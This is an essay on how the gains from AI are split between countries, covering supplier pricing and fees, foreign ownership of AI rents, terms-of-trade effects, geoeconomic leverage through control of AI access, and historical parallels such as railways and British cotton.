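W is real income, adjusted for prices and choice. Zeros mark values without AI and ones mark values with it. The first factor is the gain from lower unit costs (m), the second reflects the firms lost to the access fee (φ, compared with the domestic licence fee F), and the third is the change in national income (Y). Households spend a share α of their income on business services, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. With α = ½ and σ = 2, the three factors are 1.041, 0.949 and 0.988. Although every purchase was voluntary, their product is 0.976, which means the country is 2.4 percent poorer than it would be without AI.

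The outcome changes a lot with the fees:

| Who sets the fees | Usage fee | Access fee, as % of licence fee | Supplier's revenue | Country's real income | Unskilled real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Competition keeps both low | 0.10 | 0 | 4.5 | 121 | 86 |
| Monopolist sets both | 0.30 | 11 | 14.0 | 98 | 79 |
| Monopolist, access fee banned | 0.41 | 0 | 13.6 | 102 | 82 |
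| Monopolist, usage fee capped at 0.10 | 0.10 | 37 | 12.8 | 91 | 73 |

Whether a buying country loses income under monopoly depends on how much profit its firms made before AI, because the access fee takes part of that profit. If its firms charge 1.5 times their unit costs instead of twice, the country roughly breaks even under the monopolist's preferred fees. If they charge 1.25 times, it gains about 1.5 percent. The gap between monopoly and competition is much larger than any of these losses, so a buying country should probably worry more about missing gains than about becoming poorer.

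### Double harm, and what a cap on fees does

Cheap AI leaves unskilled workers worse off than no AI, and they lose again when a monopolist raises the price. Athey and Scott Morton call this double harm. In the example, unskilled workers' money wage rises from 0.74 under competition to 0.80 under monopoly, because business services shrink and release skilled staff who make care workers more productive. However, prices rise by more than wages. The higher fee also doesn't bring back unskilled jobs in business services, because firms either use AI or don't, and the supplier keeps the price just below the level at which they would stop using it.

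Lehr and Restrepo (2025), by contrast, find that an AI company concerned about labour-market stability should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. A company that cares about welfare in general should charge closer to its costs. Charging more makes sense if it slows adoption and gives people time to find other work, but it helps them less once firms have adopted the AI.

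The highest usage fee that firms will accept is:

p = c × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s·w

Here c is the unit cost of a firm that goes back to unskilled workers while its rivals keep using AI, and s·w is what an adopter still spends on skilled staff. In the example, the fee is 1.02 × 0.9 − 0.62, or about 0.30. A higher access fee lowers this limit, so the supplier has to trade one fee against the other. If a regulator caps one, the supplier can raise the other.

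The effect on the country depends on which fee the regulator limits. Banning access fees raises the usage fee from 0.30 to 0.41, but the country moves from a small loss to a small gain. Capping only the usage fee more than triples the access fee, leaves the country with 31 percent fewer business-service firms than before AI, and increases its loss from 2 percent to 9 percent. If a government limited the price per token, suppliers might therefore switch to expensive subscriptions or minimum-spending contracts. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulation has to cover both fees, but they warn that cutting the supplier's profit too much could weaken its incentive to improve AI.

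In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) expect wider use of AI to make industries less concentrated, because small firms that adopt it take market share from large ones. In the example, too, the number of firms rises by about 2 percent when there is no access fee, even under monopoly. It falls only when a supplier charges a high fee for access.

In this model, good jobs for displaced workers reduce their wage losses but increase the country's total loss. If the care sector could employ everyone at the old wage, unskilled real wages would fall by about 4 percent instead of 21 percent. But replacing AI with workers again would be more expensive for firms, so the monopolist could charge more, and the country as a whole would lose about 10 percent instead of 2 percent. Retraining helps workers whether or not the fees are controlled, but without control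 the supplier captures part of the benefit. This is a reason to combine the two policies, as Athey and Scott Morton propose.

The results also depend on foreigners owning the supplier. In the example, the supplier's revenue is 14, about a tenth of national income. If residents owned roughly a quarter of the company, they would earn enough from it to cancel the country's loss.

### What the owner does with the money

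Athey and Scott Morton compare a country with and without AI, but they don't track what happens to the fees after the money leaves the country. Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates what happens if the AI's foreign owner keeps investing those fees in the buying country. He has in mind Britain as the buyer and an American or Chinese company as the owner.

The simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and it runs for 600 periods. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over cognitive work. Competition drives down the return on robots and data centres, but the owner of the AI model collects a quarter of the value that the cognitive sector adds. This rent is about 13 percent of national output each period and leaves the country as a licence fee, which firms deduct from their taxable profits.

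If nobody taxes the rent, the foreign owner ends up with about 70 percent of the country's capital stock. If residents own the AI company instead, foreign ownership stays flat, but inequality is higher. The Gini coefficient of wealth, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, is about 0.60 with a domestic owner and 0.54 with a foreign one. The country looks more equal with a foreign owner because the people who collect the rent live abroad.

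Wossnig considers it cautious to assume a constant rent. If the owner's pricing power grows until the rent reaches a quarter of output, the foreign share of capital rises to 82 percent. If AI producers also displace ordinary firms and take a growing part of the economy, that share exceeds 95 percent.

These ownership figures follow largely from how trade works in the model. In the basic version, the owner can't take its money out as goods, so it has little to spend the rent on except the country's assets. Wossnig tests this by letting the owner take some of the rent home. As the share taken home rises from zero to 100 percent, foreign ownership falls from 70 percent to zero. The country then invests less, and its output settles at 70 to 75 percent of the level in the basic version. The country therefore loses either ownership or investment, or some of both in Wossnig's middle case, where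 half the rent goes home.

The size of the rent is an assumption too. Wossnig bases it on research into markups at American companies rather than on the accounts of AI developers, who he says were still losing money in June 2026. The model's depreciation and persistence rates are annual, so its 600 periods seem to represent years. The economy settles at the 70 percent level only over a very long time, and that prediction depends on one supplier keeping its pricing power throughout.

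Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the loss of income with a simple equation. Leaving out taxes and transfers, a country's disposable income is:

Inc = (1 − ζK)·rK + wH + (1 − ζAI)·pAI

The three terms are income from physical capital (rK), wages (wH) and income from AI (pAI), and each ζ is the share that foreigners own. Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 35, workers earn 45 and AI earns 20. If foreigners own a fifth of the capital and nine-tenths of the AI, residents receive 28 + 45 + 2 = 75. As in Wossnig's simulation, measured inequality may fall, because AI income is the most concentrated kind and most of it goes to foreigners.

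The two papers disagree about which foreign-owned asset will earn the most in the long run. Wossnig expects the lasting profit to come from the model, because anyone can build more data centres. Growiec and his co-authors expect AI software to become plentiful while computers and robots remain scarce. Software's share of income may rise sharply for a time, but in their framework it eventually shrinks towards zero. If AI can do all essential work, nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital. Buying its own chips and robots would protect a country well if Growiec and his co-authors are right, but much less if Wossnig is. The United States is well placed either way, since its companies lead in both models and computing power.

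### Countries that sell cheap labour

A country can also lose from AI it never buys, if AI lowers the price of its exports. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that this threatens many developing countries, whose main advantage in trade is cheap labour or natural resources. Their terms of trade would worsen, meaning that the same exports would pay for fewer imports.

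Suppose a country exports 100 million hours of call-centre work a year at $10 an hour, and AI lowers the world price to $4. If the workers' next-best jobs produce $5 an hour, they take those jobs, and the country's income from their work falls from $1 billion to $500 million. Cheaper AI at home could make up for some of this loss, but the loss would occur even without a monopoly or AI fees leaving the country.

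Resource exporters could also lose income. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, owners of natural resources receive a fixed share of world output. If AI raised world output from 100 to 110 but reduced that share from 20 percent to 15 percent, their income would fall from 20 to 16.5.

Within a country, the government can tax the winners from AI and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that most governments would have little interest in paying compensation abroad. They expect AI to favour a few very large companies in a few powerful countries, though they think China's economy has changed enough for China to be among the winners. Their paper predates the current generation of AI and explains how countries could lose income without estimating how much. Even so, the mechanism it describes is the most plausible way for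 a whole country to end up poorer, because it requires fewer special conditions than the monopoly model.

This view is a weaker argument for American capture. If AI cuts the price of call-centre work from $10 to $4, the AI supplier receives at most $4. The other $6 goes to the companies that buy the work, and perhaps to their customers, whatever country they are in.

### When the sellers compete

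In the worked example, a rival that offers equally good AI at 0.10 per unit with no access fee prevents the monopolist from charging 0.30. The supplier's revenue falls by two-thirds, and the buying country gains 21 percent instead of losing 2 percent. If the rival's AI is worse, the frontier premium limits how much extra the best supplier can charge.

Competition has a similar effect in Wossnig's simulation. As rivals and open-weight models reduce the rent, the foreign owner's share of capital falls from 69 percent towards zero. But workers' share of income barely changes, because part of the former rent goes to domestic owners of capital. The government also has little rent left to tax.

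So far the market looks more competitive than the monopoly model assumes. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that prices for the large models behind AI services have fallen and that specialised developers are challenging the large technology companies. It also finds that the structure of AI markets poses significant risks to competition. Even if model developers compete, a single dominant chip supplier could keep prices high for the final user.

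Competition between AI suppliers makes things worse for countries that export low-wage work, such as call-centre services, because cheaper AI lowers the price they can charge.

A buyer's position can also weaken over time. Athey and Scott Morton note that a country may lose skills and suppliers that are costly to rebuild once AI has replaced them. Going back to human workers then becomes more expensive, so firms will accept a higher fee for AI. They also consider a case in which a hostile trading partner gains control of a dominant AI provider. That partner might care more about weakening the buyer's industries than about making money.

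## The view that control of access becomes political power

A foreign government that controlled an AI supplier might give up some profit in return for influence. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The book examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade so that it could win concessions from its neighbours by threatening to cut them off. Hirschman accepted that both sides gain from voluntary trade, but one may lose far more than the other if the trade stops, which gives it a reason to give way.

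The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang measured how much influence countries can gain by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has a lot, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger estimate that American leverage comes largely from finance, while almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. AI could give the United States a second service that other countries find hard to replace.

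### Who controls the hubs

Hirschman looked mainly at pairs of trading partners, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at whole networks, such as the systems that carry payments and data. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers join where most others already are. Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

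The government also needs domestic laws that let it give the order. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States and its allies could both obtain information from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, and have it cut off a country. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no similar power to make them cut off a country. The American restrictions of June 2026 suggest that it has that power over AI models.

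TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* describes computing power as almost a textbook case of both effects. That description fits cloud services well, because their owners can refuse a customer and may be able to see what that customer does. It fits less well for chips that a foreign company has bought outright, since the seller learns much less and can't easily take them back. It fits AI models least well. A bank needs the payment network that other banks use, but a German machine-tool maker's AI model works just as well if no other firm has it. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, the developer sees nothing and can't withdraw the copy.

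### The most a country will concede

Clayton and his co-authors express this kind of power as a limit on what one country can demand of another. They call the country that makes the threat a hegemon. The target can accept its demand and keep access, or refuse and take its outside option, which is the best it can do without the hegemon's goods. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), they show that it will accept only if:

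cost of the demand ≤ value of keeping access − value of the outside option

Suppose losing American AI would cost a country 8 percent of its GDP because no alternative is nearly as good. The country would accept demands that cost it up to 8 percent of GDP. If a good open-weight model would reduce the loss to 3 percent, the country would accept demands that cost it only up to 3 percent, even if nobody there uses the open model yet. For a country with a GDP of 1 trillion euros, the limit falls from 80 billion euros a year to 30 billion.

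The actual concession may be much smaller. The model lets the hegemon make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but real governments bargain, and some can make threats of their own, as the Netherlands can with its chip-making machines. The hegemon's own companies also lose sales when it carries out a threat, so the target may not believe that it will. Clayton and colleagues reply that a hegemon deals with many countries over many years, and may accept a loss now so that others take its next threat seriously.

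A concession can also be worth more to the hegemon than the target loses by making it. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same economists, gives the example of American pressure on Europe to stop buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Such equipment is more useful when more countries adopt it, so each European refusal also made it less attractive to countries that Washington couldn't pressure directly. A European government deciding whether to comply would consider only its own losses. This is one reason a hegemon might ask for a policy change instead of money.

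High prices reduce political leverage because they leave the buyer with less to lose. The German firm in the earlier example pays 30 euros per task and would lose 70 without access to AI. If the price were 90 euros, it would lose only 10, and a threat to cut it off would have little effect. A government that wants influence should therefore prefer its companies to charge less, and Clayton and colleagues include subsidies for this purpose among a hegemon's tools. It would be hard for the United States to take most of the gains through prices and then obtain large concessions from the same buyers. The exception is a country that has lost the skills AI replaced, as Athey and Scott Morton fear, because losing access could then reduce its income by more than AI had raised it.

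How much a cut-off costs depends on how much the country buys from the hegemon and how easily it can switch. Clayton and colleagues derive a formula for this. Applied to AI and rewritten as the share of output lost, it becomes:

loss = 1 − (1 − Ω)^(βγ/(σ − 1))

Ω is the American share of the country's spending on AI, γ is the share of all spending on inputs that goes to AI, β measures how strongly output responds to inputs, and σ measures how readily users can switch between suppliers. With invented values of 0.05 for γ and 0.8 for β, the losses are:

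| American share of AI spending | Loss when switching is hard (σ = 2) | Loss when switching is easier (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The first serious rival reduces the loss the most. When switching is hard, an alternative that grows from 1 percent of the market to 10 percent cuts the loss by nearly half, while the next ten points of market share cut it by only 2.6 percentage points of output. The three economists make the same point about payments in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. A Chinese financial system with 10 percent of the market would be small beside the American one, but it would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure the United States can apply.

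Chinese or open-weight models could greatly weaken American leverage without being the best or the most popular. Their share of spending may understate their influence, because a country can download a good model for free. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a free Chinese model that briefly led one ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. But users still need hardware to run such a model, and much of that hardware is American.

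### Withholding several things at once

A country that loses access to American models can run an open-weight model on American chips. If it loses the chips instead, it can send requests to American models in American data centres. Each is the fallback for the other, so losing both lowers output by more than the two separate losses added together. Under the formula, if two groups of American suppliers each receive 40 percent of the country's AI spending and switching is hard, losing either group lowers output by 2.0 percent, but losing both lowers it by 6.2 percent.

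The United States can also combine the threat of cutting off AI with unrelated threats, such as cutting off access to the dollar-based financial system. Clayton and colleagues consider this ability to combine threats the main source of a hegemon's power. China does something similar in its Belt and Road Initiative, which offers developing countries loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods as a package. A government that defaults on the loans risks losing the rest.

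Joint threats can benefit the target too, because they make its promises more believable. An American company might hesitate to build a data centre in a country whose government could seize it. If a seizure would also cut that government off from American chips and dollar finance, the company has less to fear and is more likely to build. The country gets an investment it would otherwise have missed, and the United States can ask for something in return. The target accepts willingly, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model, but in this one each target is at least as well off as if it had refused.

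The hegemon can also put pressure on companies instead of their governments. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, point out that a company gives less weight than a government does to how its compliance affects the rest of the economy. If Washington told a German bank to stop using a Chinese model or lose its American cloud service, the bank would weigh its own costs and have little reason to care that Germany was becoming more dependent on American suppliers.

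### Why access to AI may become selective

None of this matters if anyone can buy as much frontier AI as they want. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects this open access to end. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), he gives three reasons, which reinforce each other.

The first is security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, and offered it only to a small group of companies, all or nearly all of them American. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model. Leicht expects the US government to turn such choices into rules, partly because its spy agencies might want to exploit software flaws before anyone fixes them. Developers also want to prevent distillation, in which rivals train models on their outputs. If a rival can do this within six months, the developer has only six months to earn back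 its research costs. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and more limits on who can use the best models directly.

The second reason is that computing power is scarce. Once Microsoft has written a program, selling another licence costs it almost nothing, so it profits from serving another country. An AI developer has to pay for the computing behind each answer, and in the earlier example this took more than half of the German firm's fee. When its chips are fully occupied, the developer can serve one customer only by turning another away. Suppose a data centre can handle 1,000 tasks an hour, and American firms want 900 while German firms want 300. To serve all the German firms, the developer would have to drop 200 American tasks. Being a large market therefore gives Germany less bargaining power over an AI company than over a software company.

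Leicht calls access to frontier models a zero-sum game, which seems too strong. Foreign customers' payments help finance new data centres, and developers can raise prices until demand fits their capacity. Falling costs won't necessarily end the shortage because, as Leicht points out, they make last year's model cheap, while the newest one has tended to become more expensive to run. Scarcity also makes threats to cut off access more believable, because a developer that can sell the same computing power to someone else loses little when Washington tells it to drop a customer.

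Scarcity alone, however, favours the buyers who pay the most, regardless of their political alignment with the United States. Access will depend on politics only if the government is involved, which is the third of Leicht's constraints. He expects that once Washington has a formal role in deciding who gets the best models, it will use that role for other purposes, because the Trump administration tends to wield American leverage "as a bundle". US firms might also get priority when American AI is scarce.

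Leicht imagines a queue for each new model. US security agencies get it first, then trusted companies that can fix the weaknesses it finds, then firms that pass strict checks. Most other people get it months later, often only inside a finished product such as a chatbot. By the time access is unrestricted, the next model is already moving through the same queue.

Security seems the weakest reason to treat allies differently from Americans. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht notes that a model any American firm can buy without much scrutiny can't be very dangerous. If Washington withheld such a model from Britain or Japan, the motive would probably be economic or political. A security motive is more plausible for models that only a few vetted companies may use, but these models account for less of the ordinary business use on which most economic gains depend.

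### Control, diffusion and leverage

People in Washington disagree about whether to use AI exports to extract concessions. Winter-Levy (2024) distinguishes three strategies in *The AI Export Dilemma*, though he calls the groupings crude and notes that people often combine them.

Supporters of control want to keep the best chips and models within a small group of close allies. Many expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years, which would make even a short lead very valuable. They worry that a country such as Saudi Arabia could steal a model from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building. Some also fear that a race among several AI powers would leave less time for safety testing than a race between two.

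Supporters of diffusion want to sell American AI as widely and quickly as possible. They include many technology companies, as well as analysts who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. In their view, the first supplier to enter a market gains a lasting advantage because switching later is expensive. They also doubt that export controls work. They argue that Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution mostly lost British firms customers and helped other countries get ahead.

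Supporters of leverage would sell the technology, but with conditions. Some would ask only for measures related to AI, such as protecting models from theft and reporting accidents. Others would ask for much more. Winter-Levy's list of possible demands includes dropping Huawei, changing trade terms, supporting American positions at the UN and letting American forces use military bases. He warns that Washington could overestimate how badly other countries need its technology, and lose the deal and the customer to China.

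Of these strategies, control gives up sales to keep a lead, diffusion maximises sales, and leverage trades some sales for concessions. Control also creates little dependence, because a country that never had access can't be threatened with losing it. Buyers have more reason to fear diffusion followed by leverage, in which American companies first become indispensable and the government then makes demands.

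US officials say that buyers needn't worry about this. *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (Muhaj and Kennedy, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science adviser, who told a summit in India that American companies can build independent AI infrastructure for other countries: "They build it; it's yours." This is partly convincing, because a country that owns its data centre and runs an open-weight model there could keep using AI during a dispute, at least until it needed new chips. But owning the data centre gives it no right to the next closed model, and if its companies rely on a closed model that runs in California, the supplier can still cut off their access.

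Leicht worries more about demands that have nothing to do with AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says the US government can go back on a deal with another country over a disagreement in any other area. He cites technology talks with Britain in which American negotiators brought up food standards. The model allows any kind of demand, provided that agreeing to it would harm the country less than refusing. A country that needed American AI badly enough might therefore agree to a request for land, a military base or mineral resources.

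### Do threats drive customers away?

Muhaj and Kennedy think the United States could lose the market by making access uncertain. Governments plan digital infrastructure years ahead, and they won't build it around a supplier that might change its rules. Most customers don't need the best model, so they can switch to a cheaper and more dependable one. Muhaj and Kennedy say customers are already leaving, but they don't measure how many.

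Other technologies provide better evidence. After Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a fairly muted effect. They also used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for responses to foreign pressure. Chinese firms responded to American controls on semiconductors by doing more research of their own, while Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less technology to China. Threats can therefore work on friendly companies while encouraging a rival to become independent.

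In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, each country expects the hegemon to take all the gains from using its service, so each bans the service and subsidises its own alternative. Everyone ends up poorer, including the hegemon. In their fuller model, countries withdraw only partly, but the hegemon can still gain by binding itself to make smaller demands. Other countries then have less reason to build alternatives, so the hegemon keeps more of its power.

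Leaving takes years, however, and a threat can be effective in the meantime. Farrell and Newman stress that a challenger to an established network must both offer a better product and persuade many users to move together. A country shut out of the existing financial system can't build another soon enough to help. Replacing AI hardware is also slow. Leicht estimates that even a fast data centre project takes 18 to 24 months, and his rough plan for a group of middle powers to build their own frontier model takes four years. (Middle powers are countries with real economic or diplomatic weight that don't build frontier AI.) Switching to another company's existing model is much quicker, so this reply is stronger for chips and data centres than for models.

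Both sides of the argument can be right, because the time it takes to replace a supplier makes a threat to cut off access effective now and gives countries a reason to start building substitutes. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country 8 percent of GDP in the first year, 6 in the second, 4 in the third, 2 in the fourth and nothing after that. The total is 20 percent of one year's GDP, and the country might give up nearly that much to avoid it. Building a substitute beforehand, at 1 percent of GDP a year for five years, would cost 5 percent. Leaving aside interest and the risk of a threat during those five years, the substitute is worth building if the chance of later facing a demand that large is above one in four.

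A government that had put the chance at one in ten might raise its estimate after watching Washington threaten a neighbour. The United States therefore has a reason to use its leverage sparingly. But Winter-Levy reports that some supporters of the leverage strategy want to use it now to make deals, because they expect American leverage to shrink anyway as China produces more chips.

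## The view that most gains go to the countries that use AI

The German machine-tool maker in the earlier example keeps 70 of the 82 euros of surplus, so it has a lot to lose from a cut-off, but most of the value also stays in Germany. Some economists expect this to be the usual outcome, with AI suppliers keeping a small part of the value the technology creates and the countries that use it keeping most of the rest.

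### Easy switching, scarce chips and slow organisations

Garicano and Saa-Requejo give three reasons for this prediction. One is that customers can switch models too easily for any developer to charge much. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and Uber and Booking.com benefit from similar network effects. A firm that sends requests to a language model has no such reason to stay, and it keeps the data it would need to adapt another model.

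Developers also have to keep reinvesting their profits, or they soon lose their lead. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI needed rescuing by 1980 because it had spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead.

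They accept that the argument is weaker where use improves the product. Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. They think something similar could happen in coding, and that AI that improves itself would be the extreme case. They doubt that it will happen in fields such as machine tools, where the useful data are on customers' servers and contracts usually bar developers from training on them. Customers could still allow developers to train on their data, for example in return for a discount.

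Another view is that chip suppliers collect the rents. AI chips accounted for 9 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025, and analysts projected 60 percent for 2026 and 90 percent for 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers that a newcomer couldn't match for years. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Nvidia and TSMC could charge far more but ration their products instead because they want the market to grow. Most of these manufacturers are Asian, so part of the rent goes to other countries rather than the United States.

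The remaining thesis is that how work is organised limits the value of AI more than how intelligent the models are. A tax authority could use today's models to flag suspicious returns, but the law requires officials to justify every adverse decision and allow an appeal, and those requirements would still apply with a cleverer model. The US government spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records under a law passed in 2009. More than a decade later, doctors spend about half their day filling in those records and about a quarter of it with patients. If good data and the authority to redesign people's work are scarce, a six-month-old model is worth nearly as much as the newest one.

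The hospital example also shows that buying a technology doesn't guarantee its benefits, since American hospitals had it and still missed much of the gain. The thesis therefore supports only the narrower claim that gains go to countries that use AI well.

### Davidson's two steps

Davidson argued that the leading country might outgrow the rest of the world, but in a May 2026 article for Forethought he also suggests that it might not, because AI companies may keep little of the surplus from AI. His reasons are that producers of general-purpose technologies often keep little and that several developers may sell similar models. The rest would go to those who provide complementary inputs, such as factories, manual labor, expert knowledge, supplier relationships and trusted brands. Most of these inputs are outside the United States, so most of the gains would go to other countries.

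The two steps fit into one formula:

US share of the gains = s + (1 − s)·u

Here s is the share of the surplus that AI suppliers keep, and u is the American share of the complementary inputs. For simplicity, the formula assumes that all the suppliers are American and that the gains stay in the country where the inputs are. The table sets u at either 25 percent, about the American share of world output, or 40 percent, in case American firms are unusually good at using AI.

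| Share kept by AI suppliers (s) | US share if u = 25% | US share if u = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 41% |
| 10% | 33% | 46% |
| 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 80% | 85% | 88% |

To get more than half of the gains, the United States needs AI suppliers to keep more than a third of the surplus if it has a quarter of the complementary inputs, or more than a sixth if it has 40 percent.

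Davidson calls the argument a hope. In the same article, he expects by default that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will make the United States overwhelmingly dominant, with 99 percent of world output, for example. The two steps describe how countries with access to frontier AI could avoid that outcome. His forecast for other countries was much less bleak in his 2025 piece, where he expected a lot of diffusion by default.

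### How much innovators usually keep

The best-known estimate of s for earlier technologies comes from the economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. He treats an innovation as something that lowers the cost of production. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $90. If the innovator keeps 7 percent of the saving, the price falls to $90.70, which includes 70 cents of extra profit. Nordhaus looked for such profits, above the normal return on capital, in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept much of the gain, profits should have risen strongly when productivity did.

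Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the gain, and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as competitors catch up. After ten years, an innovator keeps less than 1 percent. Over the life of an innovation, innovators keep an average of 2.2 percent of the surplus. In the German example, the suppliers keep 12 of the 82 euros of surplus, and about 8 of those 12 are rent above an ordinary return. If the suppliers' rent matched Nordhaus's average, it would be less than 2 euros.

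This is strong evidence against a simple version of the view that the United States will capture most of the gains. To capture more than a third, AI suppliers would have to keep nearly five times the share that Nordhaus estimated innovators kept initially, and never lose any of it. But his figure is an average over everything from patented drugs to ideas that anyone could copy, so some innovators kept much more. It also describes the split between sellers and buyers, most of whom were American, not the split between countries.

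Chip profits don't currently fit the average. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, a rate of about $260 billion a year. For that to be 2.2 percent of the surplus from AI, the surplus would have to be about $12 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world output. Even at 7 percent, it would have to be $3.7 trillion. Either chip suppliers are keeping an unusually large share, or their customers are paying now for gains they expect later.

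Most of the gains from American railways went to landowners, manufacturers and shippers rather than to the railways' owners. Catalini's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* cites estimates that in 1890 the railways earned their owners 3.5 percent a year, while the return to society as a whole was 48 percent. Investors had built too many lines and fought price wars, and more than a hundred railway companies went into receivership after the panic of 1893, but the tracks remained. Almost all the people who benefited were American, because a railway is useful only to people near it, whereas AI can serve a factory in Stuttgart as easily as one in Ohio.

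### Britain's cotton industry

Cotton is a better test of how gains move between countries, because Britain sold so much of it abroad. Richard Arkwright patented a spinning machine in 1769 and earned large profits for more than a decade. Then his patent protection ended and competitors quickly entered the market. Harley (2019) reports in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* that, relative to other goods, the price of a standard piece of printing calico fell to about a fifth of its early-1780s level by the late 1820s. He also reports that Britain's terms of trade fell by nearly half between 1800 and 1850, so the same quantity of exports bought about half as many imports.

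Suppose a British worker needs ten days to make a bolt of cloth, which sells abroad for ten bushels of wheat. Machinery cuts the work to two days, and competition cuts the price to two bushels. Ten days of work still earn ten bushels, so Britain gains nothing on the cloth it exports. Foreigners get five bolts for what they used to pay for one, and Britons gain only on the cloth they buy. If the price had fallen to one bushel, ten days of work would have earned only five bushels, and an economy that exported enough cloth could have become poorer by inventing the machine. Economists call this immiserising growth. Harley thinks it could in theory have happened to Britain, but his analysis suggests that real income rose somewhat.

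If the cotton firms had kept the gains, their profits should have been high. Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution* reconstructs the profits of three of them. Cardwell and Birley, a weaving business, earned an average of 12.5 percent a year on its capital from 1777 to 1809, or 11.4 percent after a modest salary for the partners. Samuel Greg's spinning mill earned between 9.9 and 12.9 percent a year from 1797 to 1815, depending on how fast its machines wore out. William Gray's mill lost money on average between 1801 and 1810, before counting some interest and rent that went to the family. Lenders at the time received about 5 percent, so these are ordinary returns for a risky trade. All three firms survived when many others failed, so the industry average was probably lower.

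Trade was nevertheless valuable to Britain. In *Made in America?*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008) model Britain, North America and the rest of the world, then shrink the other two regions to a twentieth of their size, which removes nearly all trade. British income per person would then have risen by 5 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s, instead of the actual 45 percent. In *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (2014), the same economists find that losing trade would have reduced British welfare by 3 or 4 percent in the 1760s but by 25 to 30 percent in the 1850s. Harley had earlier estimated that self-sufficiency would have reduced national income by only about 6 percent in 1860, so economists dispute the size of the effect. But both sides agree that foreign customers received much of the benefit from British machines. If AI follows the same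 path, the United States could also come to depend heavily on its foreign buyers.

Textile producers abroad did much less well. Harley notes that British exports effectively ended textile production elsewhere, except where governments protected it. His finding that other countries gained overall assumes that their textile workers moved to other productive work. Whether German GDP rose or fell in the earlier example depended on the same assumption.

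Britain's gains went to other countries because its firms competed with each other, and a government can interfere with that. Until 1846, the Corn Laws restricted grain imports. Foreigners who sold less grain to Britain could buy less British cloth, and since Britain was almost the only supplier of machine-made textiles, the smaller supply may have kept cloth prices abroad higher. Harley thinks the effect was probably small, because the restriction fell mostly on other British exports. The United States could deliberately try to raise prices abroad by limiting foreign sales of AI, even if its developers compete hard at home.

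### Could AI make American exports cheaper?

Britain's terms of trade fell because it got better at making its exports. American Affairs' *The Scramble for AI Computing Power* (2024) describes a similar risk for the United States, whose strengths include fields that consist largely of skilled mental work, such as higher education, culture, finance, and research and development. If AI makes such work plentiful, its price falls, and the value moves to whatever is still scarce. The United States only partly controls some of these scarce inputs, such as advanced chips from Taiwan.

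Suppose a Brazilian company pays an American consultancy $100 for a market study, and American AI can now do it for $10. Brazil gains $90 on each study. American export revenue falls by $90, although the AI supplier is American too. What happens to American income depends on the consultants. If their next-best work is worth $80, the United States earns $90 in total where it used to earn $100. If it is worth $95, the country comes out $5 ahead. (This counts the AI as costing nothing to run.)

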